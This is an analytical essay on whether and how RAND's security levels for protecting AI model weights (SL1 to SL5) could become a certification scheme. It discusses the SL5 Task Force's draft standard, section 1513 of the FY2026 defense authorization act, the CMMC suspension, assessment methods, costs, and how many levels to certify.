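RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later proposed a national program to get there.

A nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, is already working on the details. Its *About* page says it began in March 2025 and includes engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data center companies. In *Security*, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) described the mission as giving US developers the option of SL5 within three years.

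*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) followed with the first version of a standard. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning it selects and adapts controls from that NIST catalog. It starts with facilities, hardware and staff because developers must plan these years ahead. That is a good reason to define SL5 before anyone can meet it, since a developer designing a data center today needs to know what the building will have to withstand in 2029.

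One control in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* physically limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept. If a model takes up one terabyte and the connection carries one megabit per second, copying the model would take about three months, even for an attacker who had defeated every software defense. The developer would have that long to notice. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a limit like this works much better for weights than for a machine shop's drawings, which an attacker could copy in minutes.

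The draft also leaves important questions open. Those in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include whether AI chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time, and whether encryption equipment at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is good enough or developers need equipment that the National Security Agency approves for classified information. Without answers to these questions, two assessors could not reliably agree on whether a developer had reached SL5.

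### Who would ask for a certificate?

CMMC's history suggests that to sustain a level, a scheme most needs customers who require it. A developer can commit to a level in its own safety policy, but it can also rewrite the policy. It has a stronger reason to maintain its security if a customer won't sign a contract without a certificate.

DoD is the most likely such customer, because Congress has told it to write security requirements for the AI it buys. The instruction is in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). DoD must develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems it acquires, including their weights, source code and training data. It must then change its contract rules, or do something similar, so that the companies that develop, deploy, store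 or host these systems follow the framework.

The section requires security in proportion to the national security risk of theft or tampering, with priority for the most capable systems. The strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category that covers systems used for intelligence, military command and classified information. DoD would find it hard to meet these conditions with a single set of requirements for every AI supplier, but the section does not set a number of levels or mention RAND's levels.

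Congress also told DoD to build the framework, "to the maximum extent feasible", as an extension of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, and named CMMC as one of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), reads this as a direction to incorporate the framework into CMMC. The text gives DoD more freedom than that, because it requires an extension only as far as feasible and CMMC is just one of the frameworks DoD could extend.

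CMMC would be an awkward base for the strictest requirements because it protects unclassified information, and even its highest level falls short of RAND's SL3. DoD cut the number of levels from five to three in 2021, but it would probably have to add a fourth if it extended CMMC to match national security systems. It could instead keep three levels and add a separate set of requirements for the most capable AI. The law allows requirements specific to such systems but gives preference, where feasible, to requirements that suit all of DoD's software.

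### Section 1513 after the suspension

Congress gave DoD 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to provide an update on its progress on the framework, but set no deadline for finishing it. Four weeks after that date, DoD suspended Phase 2 of CMMC. The suspension left section 1513 in force, but DoD does not seem to have published the framework.

The suspension removed the outside and government assessments, the parts of CMMC that an AI scheme would need most. According to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026), the only Level 3 assessments left may be those that DoD had already scheduled. If DoD extended CMMC in its present form to AI developers, they would assess themselves, which is a weak check when a foreign intelligence service wants to steal the model weights.

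DoD does not have to wait for CMMC to recover, though. Program managers may still require additional protections where law and regulation allow, according to National Law Review, so a program office could write stricter terms into a single AI contract. Writing terms contract by contract would be impractical for tens of thousands of suppliers but manageable for a few AI developers.

The senators who wanted the AI framework knew that CMMC could be hard on small firms. Friedman (2025), in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*, reports that the Senate committee's version of the bill also ordered a report on small businesses' compliance with CMMC.

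Other proposals have no levels. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), these contractors would have to report how they prevent the theft of weights, recertify that information at least every 90 days, and report within 72 hours anything that poses an acute national security risk. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2026, and it has not become law.

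The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has a new contracting clause that protects the data agencies put into language models and get out of them, according to the Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A supplier could follow that clause closely and still protect its model weights poorly.

### The five conditions, level by level

The table below scores RAND's levels against the five conditions from CMMC. The scores are judgments, and those for buyers are the least certain because DoD has not yet said what it will require.

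| Condition | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer asks for it | Unlikely | Perhaps, for less capable models | Likely | Likely, if DoD carries out section 1513 | Possible, for the most capable models |
| It answers to a distinct kind of attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a mixed group | Yes, states | Partly, the same states trying harder |
| An outside body maintains its requirements | Partly | Partly | Partly, including SP 800-171 | Partly, including FedRAMP High | Partly, in draft |
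| Enough firms need it | Few developers would stop here | Perhaps, among smaller ones | Yes, given the stakes | Yes, given the stakes | Unclear |
| Assessors can tell it from the level below | No level below | Yes | Probably | In part | Not yet |

SL1 and SL2 would be easy to certify because they consist mostly of standard good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong passwords, and experts agree on what they should contain. But RAND left insider threats out of SL2, even though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. So a buyer worried about the theft of a dangerous model would learn little from an SL2 certificate. A small AI supplier to DoD might find one useful, although the existing CMMC 2.0 Level 2 could serve the same purpose.

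SL3 has the best overall score. NIST maintains a substantial part of it, and an assessor can observe many of the other measures, for instance by checking whether a single employee can copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

No outside body maintains the measures specific to weights at SL3 and SL4, such as the restricted interfaces. RAND published them in a research report and has no duty to update them. A certification scheme would need an owner for this material, or it would repeat DoD's experience with the custom practices. One possible solution is to build on standards that others maintain, as the SL5 drafts do. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an undated web page, starts from DoD's cloud Impact Level 6, for information classified as secret, and adds controls for AI. NIST or DoD would then maintain everything except those additions.

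### What could an assessor test?

An assessor can check many of RAND's measures with an ordinary inspection. For example, it is easy to measure a limit on how fast data can leave, or to count the people with access to the weights. But RAND's experts did not agree on how many people should have access. Some wanted a number in the low tens, and others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

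Some measures take much more judgment to assess. At SL4, the security team must be "empowered to not compromise security" when other parts of the company object. An assessor could read the policy and interview the staff, but might not find out what happens when a security review threatens to delay a product launch. Counting independent layers of defense is also harder than it looks, because two defenses that rely on the same administrator's account may both fail when an attacker steals its credentials.

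A mock attack is a better test because its result doesn't depend on how well the developer writes its policies. RAND included well-funded outside attack teams at SL3 and attempts to steal the weights at SL4. If a good team fails to get in, that is reasonable evidence that the weights are protected from criminals. It is much weaker evidence at SL5, since no hired team can reproduce the unknown vulnerabilities, recruited employees and years of preparation that a leading state could bring to a top-priority operation.

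The developer's own record wouldn't settle the matter either. RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A developer with no known thefts may have excellent security or may have failed to detect a theft.

RAND defined SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. An assessor could certify that a developer had put a list of SL5 controls in place, but I don't think anyone could honestly certify that they would work.

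Partial credit would also be misleading. Under DoD's scoring method for SP 800-171, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. But strong defenses against hacking don't protect a developer's weights if there is an unprotected copy on another server. An AI scheme should therefore require every important type of defense. It should also let developers meet a requirement in different ways, because RAND expected the best setup to vary between organizations.

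### Few firms with large budgets

An AI scheme would cover far fewer firms at its upper levels than CMMC does. DoD announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. The Senate bill would apply only to contractors that have at least $100 million in DoD contracts for AI and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

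These developers can afford much more than a machine shop can. The engineering costs that DoD expected a larger firm to pay over three years for CMMC 2.0 Level 3 equal about 3 percent of the $1 billion in the bill's research test. SL4 and SL5 would cost more, but RAND did not estimate how much.

The number of firms is not much of an obstacle under the N × s model, either. If a level costs $2 million a year to maintain, as assumed earlier, and there are eight developers, the level is worth keeping if it saves each of them more than $250,000 a year. Even if it cost $50 million a year, it would need to save each developer only $6.25 million. A developer that could stay at SL3 without building an isolated network would probably save more than that. But the calculation leaves out the harm from placing a developer too low, which could be far greater for a dangerous AI model than for a missile part.

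There would also be fewer assessments, though each would take longer. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and use on a customer's own premises. If eight developers each needed a separate assessment for each setting, there would be 40 assessments. If each took ten people three months, the total would be 100 person-years of work, which a government team of about 33 people could do in three years. The harder part would be finding 33 people who know both AI data centers and how intelligence services operate.

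With so few assessments, there would be little chance to check whether assessors are consistent. CMMC assessors can compare hundreds of similar small networks, but two AI developers' data centers may differ so much that assessing one does little to help a team judge the other.

The objection to cost remains, but a developer in a close race may care more about a month's delay than about $20 million. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Congress anticipated the concern about delay in section 1513, which requires DoD to weigh slower AI development against the benefits of better security.

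Small firms could still have a problem, because the section covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system for DoD. A ten-person company that trains a small model to spot cracks in aircraft parts would count, even though few spies would want its weights. Congress told DoD to tailor the requirements to the technology and the company's role, so the framework will need an undemanding lower tier. The law firm Freshfields expects AI suppliers to repeat what happened with earlier defense security rules. According to its *AI supply chain and security*, some companies accepted those terms without taking the time to understand them, while those that prepared early gained an advantage.

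### Attackers improve

A level defined by the attackers it protects against has to change when those attackers' capabilities change. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. RAND treated access to many unknown software vulnerabilities as a reason to require four security layers at SL4. If criminal groups start using AI to find such vulnerabilities in large numbers, a developer with the two layers of SL3 might no longer be safe from them, even though its certificate is still valid.

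The scheme's owner could keep the list of measures fixed, as DoD has done with Revision 2 of SP 800-171. Developers would know what to build, but "SL3" would gradually stop meaning protection from criminals. Or the owner could preserve the meaning of "SL3" by updating the list, which might require a developer to rebuild part of a data center soon after passing.

I think dated editions would be the best compromise. The scheme's owner would review the requirements every year, and a certificate would state which edition a developer met, such as the 2027 edition of SL3, so buyers could see how old the requirements were. Measures that take years to build would need longer notice, which is another reason to publish SL5 requirements early.

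CMMC certificates last three years, which is probably too long for a scheme covering AI model weights. In that time, a developer can train a new model, open another data center and hire hundreds of people. The Senate bill's 90-day reports would keep DoD better informed, but the developer would write them itself, so they should only supplement outside assessments.

### Five levels, fewer, or one bar?

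The argument for five levels is that people already use them to plan. RAND generally recommends that a developer properly implement one level's measures before investing heavily in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. Five steps make that advice easier to follow. If the scale ended at SL3, developers might build facilities that they could never upgrade to resist attacks by a state.

But a planning step doesn't need a certificate, just as CMMC 1.0's Level 2 didn't. An SL1 certificate would be even less useful to a frontier developer, since SL1 protects against little more than amateur attackers.

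A scheme with fewer levels would be simpler, but merging SL3 and SL4 would be the worst way to reduce the number, because a buyer could no longer tell from the certificate whether a developer had protected its weights from states or only from criminals and insiders.

Merging SL4 and SL5 would create problems, though the case for it is stronger because both levels concern states. They differ in how much a state wants the weights, which a developer can only guess. But their requirements also differ, far more than those of CMMC 1.0's Levels 4 and 5 did. A merged level that used SL4's measures would remove the target developers need for long-term planning. If it used SL5's measures instead, nobody could pass for years, and a developer that had reached SL4 would get no recognition for it.

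The case for a single standard is stronger for AI than it was for CMMC. Levels help a buyer sort thousands of suppliers it can't study individually. A buyer choosing among eight AI developers can read a full assessment of each, and it learns more from 50 pages about a developer's weaknesses than from a level number. A single standard also prevents a program office from choosing a level that is too low.

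A single required level for all suppliers would be hard to choose. SL3 would leave the most capable models open to theft by states, and nobody could yet meet SL5. SL4 might be right for a frontier model but far too strict for a company that inspects aircraft parts for cracks. DoD could exempt smaller suppliers, but it would then have two sets of requirements, which amounts to two levels.

I would keep RAND's five levels for planning and issue certificates only for SL3 at first. The gaps in numbering need not confuse anyone, since DoD's cloud scale also has gaps. Small suppliers of ordinary AI could stay under CMMC 2.0 Level 2. SL4 certificates should wait until two government teams have separately assessed the same developer and reached the same result. If their results differ, the requirements need more work before a buyer relies on them.
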